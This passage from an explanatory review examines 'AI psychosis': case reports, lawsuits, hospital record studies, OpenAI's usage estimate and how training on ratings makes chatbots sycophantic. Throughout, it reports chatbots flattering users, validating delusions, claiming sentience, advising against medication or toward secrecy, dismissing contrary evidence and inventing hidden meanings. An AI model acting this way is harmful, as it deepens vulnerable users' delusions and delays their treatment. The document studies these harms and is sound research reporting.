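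No chat log is available for Caldwell and Ho's patient, so his case shows little about what chatbots write. He asked the AI questions, gathered material on "quantum research" with it and used it to generate symbols, one of which reminded him of a symbol from his childhood. The doctors suspect that he got worse because he felt he had to spend longer and longer hours working with the AI and slept less. That could have happened even with a chatbot that never flattered him.

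### Torres, Brooks and other press cases

The *New York Times* report of 13 June 2025 opened with Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions. He then asked it about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in a false world to wake it from within. It advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and spend less time with other people. Torres and his mother told the newspaper that he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. A psychiatrist would also want to know how much ketamine he was taking and when.

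Allan Brooks, a father and recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi that led to more than 300 hours of chat. The same newspaper reported in August 2025 that over three weeks he had come to believe he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics with enormous practical uses.

Both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering or misleading them but kept using it. When Torres accused it of lying, it responded with a confession that it had manipulated him. He took the confession as a sign that the AI was sentient and was reforming itself, and he set out to protect its new morality. Brooks asked for an honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times, and ChatGPT's answers kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in his discovery only after he described it to Google's Gemini, which responded that it was almost certainly false.

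Sycophancy warnings are meant to make users suspicious of the chatbot, but these two men already were. They had no independent way to resolve their doubts, so they took them to the chatbot itself, and its answer, whether a confession or more praise, became part of the delusion. Brooks got out of his by asking elsewhere, which suggests that a warning might do more if it told people where to check. These two cases can't show how often suspicion fails to protect people, because someone who grew suspicious early and closed the app would not have made the news.

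Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist at King's College London who wrote up the drug-induced case with Shah, led a review of press cases that *The Lancet Psychiatry* published in March 2026. An earlier version covered 17 cases, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Morrin's team found three common themes. People believed that they had received a revelation about the nature of reality, that the AI was sentient or divine, or that they had a romantic bond or other attachment with it. Torres first believed he had received a revelation, then that the AI was sentient. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes a later case similar to the romantic theme. Micky Small, 54, went to a beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with a fellow writer named Aven, but nobody came.

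The review found clear signs of delusions in these cases but no hallucinations or disordered thought, which Morrin sees as a difference from chronic disorders such as schizophrenia. Some clinical reports do describe such symptoms. The girl in London heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and both Ms. A and Caldwell and Ho's patient were disorganised on admission. Press accounts may have missed these symptoms, because journalists write about beliefs, which make a story and are recorded in the chat log, and few journalists would know how to test for disordered thought. But the man in Shah and Morrin's report denied having hallucinations, so the pattern Morrin describes does occur in patients whom doctors have examined.

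### The Human Line Project reports

A much larger collection comes from the Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, which gathered accounts through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, after discarding duplicates and responses with too little detail. In 95 accounts the writers described their own experience, and in the other 90 they described someone else's, usually a relative's or partner's. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

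The raters judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 accounts (55%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47 of the 102, compared with 18 for religious themes and 16 for scientific or pseudoscientific discoveries. Fifty of the 102 described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Among all 185 accounts, only three described it challenging them. Thirty-nine mentioned a hospital admission, and four, all written about somebody else, described a death by suicide.

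These numbers depend a good deal on what the form asked. The version for relatives and friends asked whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real, and 46% of those accounts contain that theme, against 17% of the first-hand ones. It also asked about isolation, which relatives and friends mention far more often (84% against 31%). It did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the overall figure for previous mental illness, 32%, is almost certainly too low. Among people writing about themselves it was 55%, although only 8% reported a psychotic disorder, the kind of history that would have marked them as being at special risk of psychosis.

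The count of validated beliefs has a similar weakness. The chatbot may also have validated beliefs in some of the other 52 delusional cases. The relatives' form had no question about the chatbot's replies, and many relatives may never have read them. Morrin and colleagues warn against treating an unmentioned outcome as one that did not happen.

The raters agreed only moderately about who was deluded. They gave the same code to 71% of the accounts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Short accounts written afterwards often omit how firmly the person held the belief and what happened when somebody questioned it, and without those facts a delusion can look much like an enthusiasm. Kappa was lower still, at 0.35, on whether the episode was the person's first mental illness. The raters eventually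 coded 83 accounts as first episodes, a count that would matter most for deciding whether chatbots harm healthy people but is among the least reliable in the study.

Most of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT began to carry memories from one chat to another. They add that rising use might explain the pattern. The timing of the form might explain some of it, because the form opened in August 2025, when people were likely to report recent events and newspapers were running many similar stories.

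The respondents selected themselves by finding a support group for people harmed by AI and filling in a form about harm, so the 55% applies only to them and not to chatbot users in general. Morrin and colleagues present the study as an early safety signal and make no claim about prevalence or cause. The support group's chief executive co-wrote the study, and Morrin and another author receive OpenAI funding for other research, though the King's College team did the coding independently.

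### What recurs across the cases

Lost sleep is the most consistent feature of the clinical cases. Four of the six patients had slept badly or hardly at all before reaching hospital, and the Danish man is the only one recorded as sleeping normally. Since sleep loss can trigger mania, a chatbot may do harm by keeping a person awake as well as by agreeing with them. The girl in London said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to her chatbot, which she called "a replacement friend".

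Three of the six cases involved stimulants or other drugs, or four if energy drinks count. Several patients also withdrew from other people as they became more involved with the chatbot. The man in Shah and Morrin's report later wrote that he had ignored his family, friends and doctors. Withdrawal removes the people most likely to contradict a delusion, but it's also a common early sign of psychosis, so it's consistent with both a harmful chatbot and an illness that was already developing.

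In the two logs that the doctors quote most fully, the chatbot told a person who was becoming psychotic, "You're not crazy". Both people were using GPT-4o, so the similarity may be specific to that model. ChatGPT accounts for 68% of the Human Line Project reports, but this may only reflect its popularity. Newer models may respond differently. Ms. A had difficulty manipulating GPT-5, although she relapsed while using it.

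The chat logs are good evidence about the order of events. They can show that a user raised an idea first, that the chatbot elaborated on it, and that the user then wrote with more conviction, but not what would have happened with a different reply or no chatbot. Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 900 million a week. Among so many people, some will become psychotic for unrelated reasons, and their chats will also fill with delusions. To tell those cases from the ones in which the chatbot made a difference, researchers need to know about people who had similar conversations and stayed well, but case reports don't cover them. Studies of medical records come closer to providing this comparison because they start from a whole group of patients.

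There are fewer independent cases than the number of publications suggests, because the same person can appear in several sources. Brooks appears in a newspaper, a psychiatric typology and a lawsuit, and a support group's accounts may include people whom journalists have already interviewed.

### Suicide, dependence and the lawsuits

The best-known lawsuits over chatbots concern teenagers' suicides rather than delusions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024 after long and intimate exchanges with chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the exchanges led to his death. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her suit and several others. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that they disclosed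 no terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy and is looking for a buyer, according to Harrison Dupré's October 2026 report, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

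The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible.

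An order in San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined 12 suits against OpenAI on 3 February 2026, including Raine's and Brooks's. The judge found that the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling, but did not rule on the facts. In requesting joint handling, the plaintiffs' lawyers stated that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which the clinical reports published so far do not establish.

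The lawyers also allege that OpenAI fostered dependence through features such as memory for intimate details, human mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. Some evidence of dependence comes from outside the courts. Raters found compulsive chatbot use in 24 of 185 Human Line Project accounts, meaning that people had lost control over their use and either put it before other activities or continued despite recognised harm. When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, lawyers for the families worried about how dependent teenagers would cope if the chats ended suddenly. Even protective changes may therefore need to be introduced carefully.

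Other suits do involve delusions. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whom her son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's estate is also suing, and alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. A court has allowed the second suit to continue (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*), but such a ruling does not establish that the allegations are true. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Hill had longed to communicate with a dead loved one, much as Ms. A had. The resemblance is suggestive, but Hill's account comes from her lawyers, and no doctor has published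 an examination of her.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, and they list encouraging delusions among the harms. Private plaintiffs argue that OpenAI sold users a badly designed product and failed to warn them of ChatGPT's risks. To succeed on the failure-to-warn claim, they will generally have to show that an adequate warning would have made a difference to the person who was harmed.

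## How common the harm is and whether chatbots cause it

Two teams, one in Tennessee and one in Denmark, have studied how often the harm occurs by searching the records of everyone their psychiatric services treated. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania.

### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). To count them, Bergson and colleagues searched the centre's notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". The search covered 215,712 mental health patients and more than 578,000 encounters, the latter figure from Лищук's *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (2026). The team excluded records that were unrelated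 to AI or whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis, which left 187 encounters with 73 patients. Three raters then read and sorted these patients' notes.

| Group | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use worsened the psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

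The 28 patients in the top row are 0.013% of the 215,712 mental health patients, or about one in 7,700. Most of those patients were unlikely to be counted, because they had no psychosis or did not use chatbots. The rate among people with psychosis who use chatbots must be higher, but nobody knows how many such people the centre treated. Dividing 28 by the 45 patients with recorded chatbot use gives 62%, which is far too high, since doctors are more likely to record a patient's chatbot use when it seems to have done harm. The true risk is somewhere between 0.013% and 62%.

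Twenty-eight cases in 40 months is fewer than one a month at a large medical centre. At that rate an individual doctor could easily see none, which is compatible with what Torous told the Harvard Gazette about the missing wave of patients. A psychiatrist interviewed for the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* had heard of patients whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered but had not yet treated one. Lee (2026) reports in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* that the psychiatrist Iris Sommer, who did not take part in the Vanderbilt study, thought the number of cases surprisingly low. The number may even be higher than at a typical hospital of that size, because the Vanderbilt team looked for cases after noticing a rise.

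The raters also classified the chatbot's contribution using the four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed. They classed it as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), as the object of the delusion in six (21%) and as a catalyst for new symptoms in three (11%). Lee and 刘 (2026), in *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状*, both report no cases in the fourth role, coauthor, and one patient who fitted no role, whereas Лищук counts one case as coauthor.

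The Vanderbilt raters classed surprisingly few chatbots as coauthors, given that several published chat logs show ChatGPT helping to invent the story of a user's delusion. But the raters were working from doctors' notes, and a note that a chatbot "confirmed" a patient's ideas doesn't show who thought of them first. Someone reading the logs might class some of the 18 amplifiers as coauthors. Nobody has yet validated the four roles as a clinical rating scale.

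### Why first episodes stand out

Patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use were much more likely to be in a first episode than the neutral users (p = 0.006) or the patients with delusions about AI (p = 0.03). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not differ. Chatbots supply answers at any hour, and Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" because their experiences are new and confusing.

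Doctors' note-taking could produce some of the same pattern. Lee points out that first-episode patients may get longer initial interviews, which give chatbot use more chance to come up. Age may also contribute, because the 28 patients were younger than the others (p = 0.02), with a median age of 27.5, and young adults are the most likely to be having a first episode. The neutral group also had only 17 patients, so two or three more first episodes there would have weakened the contrast considerably.

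The raters did not assume that the chatbot had caused a first episode. Even if all three cases in which they classed it as a catalyst were first episodes, they gave it another role, or none of the four, in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes. An amplifier can worsen prodromal symptoms, according to the definition that Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* takes from the original typology. These symptoms are subtler changes, such as suspicion, poor sleep or withdrawal, that often precede a first episode. A person with no psychiatric history can therefore already be unwell when the long conversations begin.

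### The Danish records

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard made a similar search in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million residents. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), they searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, such as "ChatJPT". The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

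The researchers identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five), where patients had used chatbots to fixate on counting calories. A few had mania or obsessive-compulsive symptoms. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to learn about their symptoms or for company, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

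The 38 patients make up 0.07% of those treated, and the 11 with delusions make up 0.02%, or about one in 4,900. That is close to Vanderbilt's rate for worsened psychosis, although the Danish team counted cases even when the harm was only potential. The two results only weakly confirm each other, because both teams would have missed patients for the same reasons.

### Why record searches undercount

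Only about one in 430 of the Danish patients had a chatbot mentioned in their notes, though far more must have used one by the middle of 2025. Doctors in the region did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes include a case only if the subject came up and someone wrote it down. Østergaard told Aarhus University that the study had found "only the tip of the iceberg". He is right that cases are missing, but nobody can tell from the search how many.

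Patients may say little about their chatbot use because they are embarrassed or because the chatbot advised secrecy, as it did with the Danish man who became manic. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, adds that in some reported cases the patient admits to using a chatbot but not to what they told it, so the doctor doesn't know that the conversations involve the delusion. A record search also misses everyone who never reaches a psychiatrist, and the Danish one could miss patients whose doctors named another product without calling it a chatbot.

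Some of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI may have been using chatbots without anyone recording it. If chatbots had worsened psychosis in all 28, the number of cases would double to 56, or 0.026%, still a small share. The count can also be too high if a family wrongly blames the chatbot and the doctor writes that down, because a rater reading the note two years later has no way to check it.

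### OpenAI's estimate and the missing base rate

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company published an estimate of its own. It put the share of weekly users who show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania at about 0.07%, and the share of messages at 0.01%. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently given the number of weekly users as 800 million. The multiplication is simple:

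0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

This figure does not measure the harm, though it is widely cited as if it did. Au Yeung and colleagues observe that nobody can tell from it whether these users have AI-associated delusions or a psychosis unconnected with the chatbot. The Decoder reports that OpenAI calls its numbers rough and says its risk categories overlap.

OpenAI's percentage alone can't show whether chatbots cause harm, because it comes without a base rate, the number of people who would show the same signs if chatbots did no harm. Suppose, for illustration, that three users in every 1,000 have a psychotic illness and that a quarter of them write something in a given week that reveals it. That would be 0.075% of users, or 600,000 people, slightly more than OpenAI's estimate of 560,000, even before counting anyone with mania. If only one in 20 revealed it, the expected number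 would fall to 120,000, and the other 440,000 would need explaining.

The estimate also covers a single week. If different people show these signs in different weeks, the total over a year is much larger than 560,000, but the base rate for a year is also higher than for a week. OpenAI's 0.07% and Vanderbilt's 0.013% can't sensibly be compared, because OpenAI looked for any sign of illness among the general public in one week, while the Vanderbilt raters looked for illness that a chatbot had made worse, among psychiatric patients over more than three years.

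The estimate does show that a great many people who may be psychotic or manic are talking to ChatGPT at any given time, so any effect it has on them, good or bad, occurs on a large scale.

### Did the harm rise with GPT-4o?

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 (86%) came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that critics called sycophantic. Bergson and colleagues draw attention to the timing, but about 23 of the roughly 40 months they studied also came after the release. At a steady rate, around 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in that period anyway.

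Twenty-four is still clearly more than 16. If the underlying rate had been constant, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times, so the rate of *recorded* cases almost certainly rose, from about one every four months to about one a month. The rise is hard to interpret because more people were also using chatbots, and for more purposes. From the spring of 2025, newspapers also covered "AI psychosis" heavily, which would have prompted doctors to ask about chatbot use and families to mention it. In Denmark too, according to Aarhus University, notes of potentially harmful chatbot use became more frequent over time.

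The link to GPT-4o itself is weaker still. In the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the search term "ChatGPT" matched for only 15 of the 28 patients (53.6%). Some of the others may have been using a rival product not based on GPT-4o. The 17 neutral users provide an easy comparison. If they cluster after May 2024 as strongly as the 28 do, wider use and better recording would be enough to explain the timing. A cluster among the harmed patients alone would be evidence that GPT-4o contributed, though doctors' growing alertness to harm could also produce it.

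### Four different causal claims

"Chatbots cause psychosis" can mean that they start an illness, worsen one, give a delusion its content, or delay treatment. The evidence for these claims is very uneven.

The claim that chatbots can start an illness is the most alarming and has the weakest support. Three catalyst cases among 215,712 patients is very few, and a rater can call a patient "previously healthy" only as far back as the notes go. Pierre and colleagues leave it unclear how many of the cases in the press are new illnesses and how many are existing ones that got worse. Their co-author Sarma takes the possibility of new illness seriously. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, he compares a chatbot to sleep loss and certain drugs, which can precipitate psychosis in people who might never otherwise have had it. The Michigan psychiatrist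 likewise thinks a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts could be a new kind of trigger, alongside a first strong drug or the end of a relationship. He thinks the trigger lowers the threshold for illness in someone with an underlying vulnerability. If so, removing it might prevent the illness, or only delay it until the person meets another trigger.

The evidence that chatbots worsen existing illness is better. Most of the Vanderbilt cases involve worsening, the Danish delusions probably do too, and the chat logs contain replies that could make an illness worse. Sheffield says that generative AI could worsen psychosis in people at high risk or in its early stages, but by Lee's account she also says that her team's study cannot establish whether AI use causes or worsens it. The raters saw patients who got worse while using a chatbot, but illnesses of this kind also get worse without one.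 Sheffield can still think worsening is likely for reasons beyond the study.

Chatbots' influence on the content of delusions is their easiest effect to demonstrate and the least disputed. A man who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him plainly got the material from ChatGPT. The 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI-themed delusions and no recorded use are a reminder that people can also pick up the theme from the news. Content matters because it influences what a person does, though doctors sometimes treat it as secondary. Someone who believes he must keep a secret, or that his mother is spying on him, may act differently from someone who thinks he has solved a problem in physics.

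The possibility that chatbots delay treatment gets less attention than it deserves. Shah and Morrin count the chatbot among the factors that affected their patient's engagement with treatment, and Noah encouraged the 19-year-old to skip doses. This kind of harm can occur however the illness began. Across all users, chatbots could instead reduce delay, because some people learn from a chatbot that their experiences are symptoms and go to a doctor sooner. Searches of hospital records are poorly suited to measuring the overall effect, since most people enter those records only after the delay is over.

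### When the illness comes first

Becoming psychotic may itself make people use chatbots more. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog, describes a Yale University study that found an average of about 22 months between early changes and a full psychotic episode. On that average, someone who began marathon chats six months before reaching hospital would already have been changing for 16 months. By then they may have been sleeping little and finding friends harder to talk to, while a chatbot was available at any hour. Sheffield's explanation of why these patients are vulnerable fits this account as well as it fits her own, because someone eager for answers will look for them.

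The speed of some cases seems to count against this, but it is measured from a later starting point than the Yale figure. According to the same blog post, symptoms in several patients intensified over only a few days of sustained chatting, much faster than first-episode psychosis usually develops. Those days run from symptoms that somebody had already noticed, whereas Yale's 22 months run from the first subtle change, which a family may recognise only in hindsight. Mania and drug-induced psychosis can also come on within days, and both are common among the published cases.

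A third factor, such as a bereavement, a break-up or a run of sleepless nights, could also lead a person to a chatbot and separately trigger psychosis if they are predisposed to it. The chatbot may still contribute, because illness may prompt the first long conversations and the replies may then worsen the illness. Separating these effects requires knowing how the person used chatbots before their first symptom.

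### Who appears to be most at risk

Early-stage psychosis is the best-supported risk factor, subject to the reservations already given about how doctors record it. The 28 Vanderbilt patients did not differ significantly from the other two groups in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, though only large differences would be detectable in groups this small. Men made up 67.9% of the 28 and 65.8% of all 73 patients, so being male hardly distinguishes the 28, although many press accounts suggest it is a risk.

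People with an established illness are also at risk, and Østergaard cautions those with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. But 17 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were having their first psychotic episode, so at most 11 could have truthfully said yes if a company had asked whether they had been psychotic before. Questions about sleep, or about beliefs the person has stopped sharing with friends, might identify more of the patients, but would also raise many false alarms.

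Hudon and Stip, whose list Lee summarises, describe the evidence as early and add loneliness, trauma, lack of sleep, drug use and long sessions alone at night. Most of these are known risks for psychosis in general, so they may identify people who would fall ill with or without a chatbot. The main evidence for adolescents is a review of 36 press cases, described in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which found severe outcomes disproportionately among the young. However, newspapers are more likely to cover a child's death than an adult's week in hospital, and the review counted suicides as well as psychosis as severe outcomes.

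### What would settle it

A case-control study could test whether chatbots help to start the illness. Researchers would recruit people in a first episode and compare them with people of the same age, sex and neighbourhood who had stayed well. Both groups would share their chat logs, which are dated and do not depend on memory. Interviewers who had not seen the logs would establish when each patient's first symptoms appeared. If patients had chatted more than the controls or received more agreeable replies before that date, and sleep, drugs and isolation did not explain the difference, this would be strong evidence that chatbots help to start the illness. If patients' use rose only after that date, it would be more likely that the illness had increased their use. The main weakness of this design is that people with paranoid delusions may not consent to sharing their chat logs.

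A cohort study avoids some of this by enrolling people while they are well and following them, and Shah and Morrin call for long-term studies of whole populations. Such studies would need to be very large. If three in 10,000 young adults became psychotic in a year (again an illustrative figure), a cohort that size would yield three cases, too few to compare heavy users with light ones. Following people whom clinics have already identified as at high risk would produce far more cases from fewer volunteers, but the result would apply only to people like them.

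Sarma, Pierre and colleagues at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. This should help show whether chatbots worsen existing illness, since it can show whether symptoms follow particular kinds of exchange. The patients are already ill, so the study could not by itself show whether chatbots make healthy people psychotic.

Researchers could also test whether chatbots worsen existing illness with the kind of experiment Østergaard has asked for. They could take patients who already use a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version that agrees less. It would be unethical to assign healthy people to a flattering chatbot and wait for psychosis. Delay in treatment is the simplest of the four effects to measure, because researchers need only the dates of each patient's first symptom and first treatment, and a record of what the chatbot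 advised in between.

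## How sycophancy strengthens a false belief

Researchers who think chatbots worsen delusions mostly blame the chatbots' tendency to agree with users. A friend who hears a strange idea will usually express doubt eventually, but a chatbot may keep agreeing for weeks. This tendency comes largely from how companies train their models.

### Why training rewards agreement

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score samples of the model's replies, and engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Often a second program learns to predict the scores, so that training can use far more replies than people could read. If raters give slightly better marks to replies that share their opinions, each round of adjustment makes such replies a little more common,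 even if nobody intends to reward flattery.

Dohnány and colleagues trace this preference to well-known human biases. People favour information that supports their existing beliefs, and they tend to reason towards comforting conclusions. The team also describes sycophancy as a "proxy failure". The company wants replies that are accurate, fair and good for the user, but it trains on ratings, which only roughly measure those qualities. A thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone at the time, not how that person was doing a month later. The side effects of such training are also hard to predict. In one study the team cites, training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' mistakes.

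Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may treat a user's guess as a request for supporting examples. It may also continue in line with the user's belief because most text is consistent with what came before it. They cite tests of seven model families in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% between models.

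The same tendency can also mislead a suspicious user. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots often reverse their position too readily when challenged. ChatGPT's seemingly honest confession to Eugene Torres may have been one more case of the chatbot agreeing with him.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, and users soon complained that the chatbot was praising almost anything they proposed. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and restored an earlier version. It said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signals that had limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and users who tried it before its general release had seemed to like it.

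OpenAI's update is fairly good evidence that training on approval can produce sycophancy, because the company changed the training and the behaviour followed. However, the same update included other changes, which may have contributed. The update can't explain most of the reported delusions, because it was in general use for only a few days, whereas the harm in the Human Line Project accounts began over a period of months.

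Sycophancy continued after the withdrawal and in models after GPT-4o. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots through the interface customers use. ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but the updated models still behaved badly to a substantial degree.

### The proposed feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues describe how a chatbot and a user can strengthen each other's beliefs over a long exchange, which they call "bidirectional belief amplification". A single flattering reply may do little harm. But when a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot agrees in fluent, confident language, the user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. The user writes the next message with more certainty, and the chatbot replies with more certainty too. They compare this to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition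 in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

The user's habits of thought affect how quickly a false belief strengthens. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which psychologists call "jumping to conclusions", so a few validating replies may be enough to strengthen the belief. Socially anxious people may come to prefer a chatbot that never rejects them, and then have fewer conversations in which somebody might question the belief.

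To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbots had instructions to take one of six attitudes, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Each side's paranoia rating predicted the other's in the next message, with a coefficient of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

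The simulation shows that this model picks up paranoia from the text it is replying to. It provides very little evidence about people, because the "user" was the same model, with the same tendency to match its partner. As evidence from real people, Augustin and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot, who found that interacting with AI amplified people's perceptual and emotional biases more than interacting with other people did, and that small errors of judgement grew with repetition. However, those AI systems were not chatbots, and the judgements had nothing to do with delusions.

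Augustin and colleagues think sycophancy works together with two other features of chatbots. One is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot picks up the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. A chatbot can do this without agreeing with the user, but doing so may build rapport and trust. They cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, in which the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users drifted more gradually towards the model's style.

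The other is "hyperpersonalized generation", in which the chatbot makes new material out of the user's history and ideas. Stein-Erik Soelberg, for example, asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. It praised his "great eye", which was ordinary sycophancy. It then reportedly supplied the messages itself, telling him the receipt contained references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

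Augustin and colleagues suspect that sycophancy matters most of the three features. They cite evidence that models agree more when users state a belief with greater certainty and in the first person. If so, a user whose conviction is growing will receive increasing agreement. They present the framework as a hypothesis and use *folie à deux* only as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs to share.

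### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues analysed the fullest record of real spirals, the chat logs of 19 people. Some of these people had already appeared in widely read news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. One participant supplied 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total.

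The team wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, such as claim consciousness or express romantic interest. A language model then labelled each message with the codes that fitted it, using the three previous messages as context. To check the labels, three people judged each of 560 sampled messages. Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) between the model and the majority of the people was 0.566. Agreement among the people was only slightly higher (0.613 on a similar scale).

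The automatic coder also tended to apply codes too often. In a random sample of 280 messages, it applied the code being checked 49 times, while human reviewers applied it only 25 times. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high for at least some codes, though patterns such as one kind of message following another may be more reliable.

By the automatic count, chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Chatbots implied or claimed that they were sentient in 21.2% of messages, and in 36.3% they summarised what the user had just said to show understanding. The team counts these summaries as sycophantic, although therapists use them too, so its total of more than 70% sycophantic messages includes many that would be harmless in another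 setting.

Chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, took the idea further and then told the user how exceptional it was. In an account from Stanford University (2026), Moore says chatbots are trained to be "overly enthusiastic", which he thinks can destabilise someone already primed for delusion.

Some chatbots also dismissed evidence against the delusion. One user, who believed the AI was sentient and suffering, showed it articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted this. The chatbot rejected the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for uncovering something others were suppressing. A chatbot could similarly dismiss an on-screen warning if a user asks about it.

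Affection followed a similar pattern. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation also tended to be more than twice as long. Declarations of love may keep people talking, but people who were already going to talk for a long time may also be more likely to reach the subject of love.

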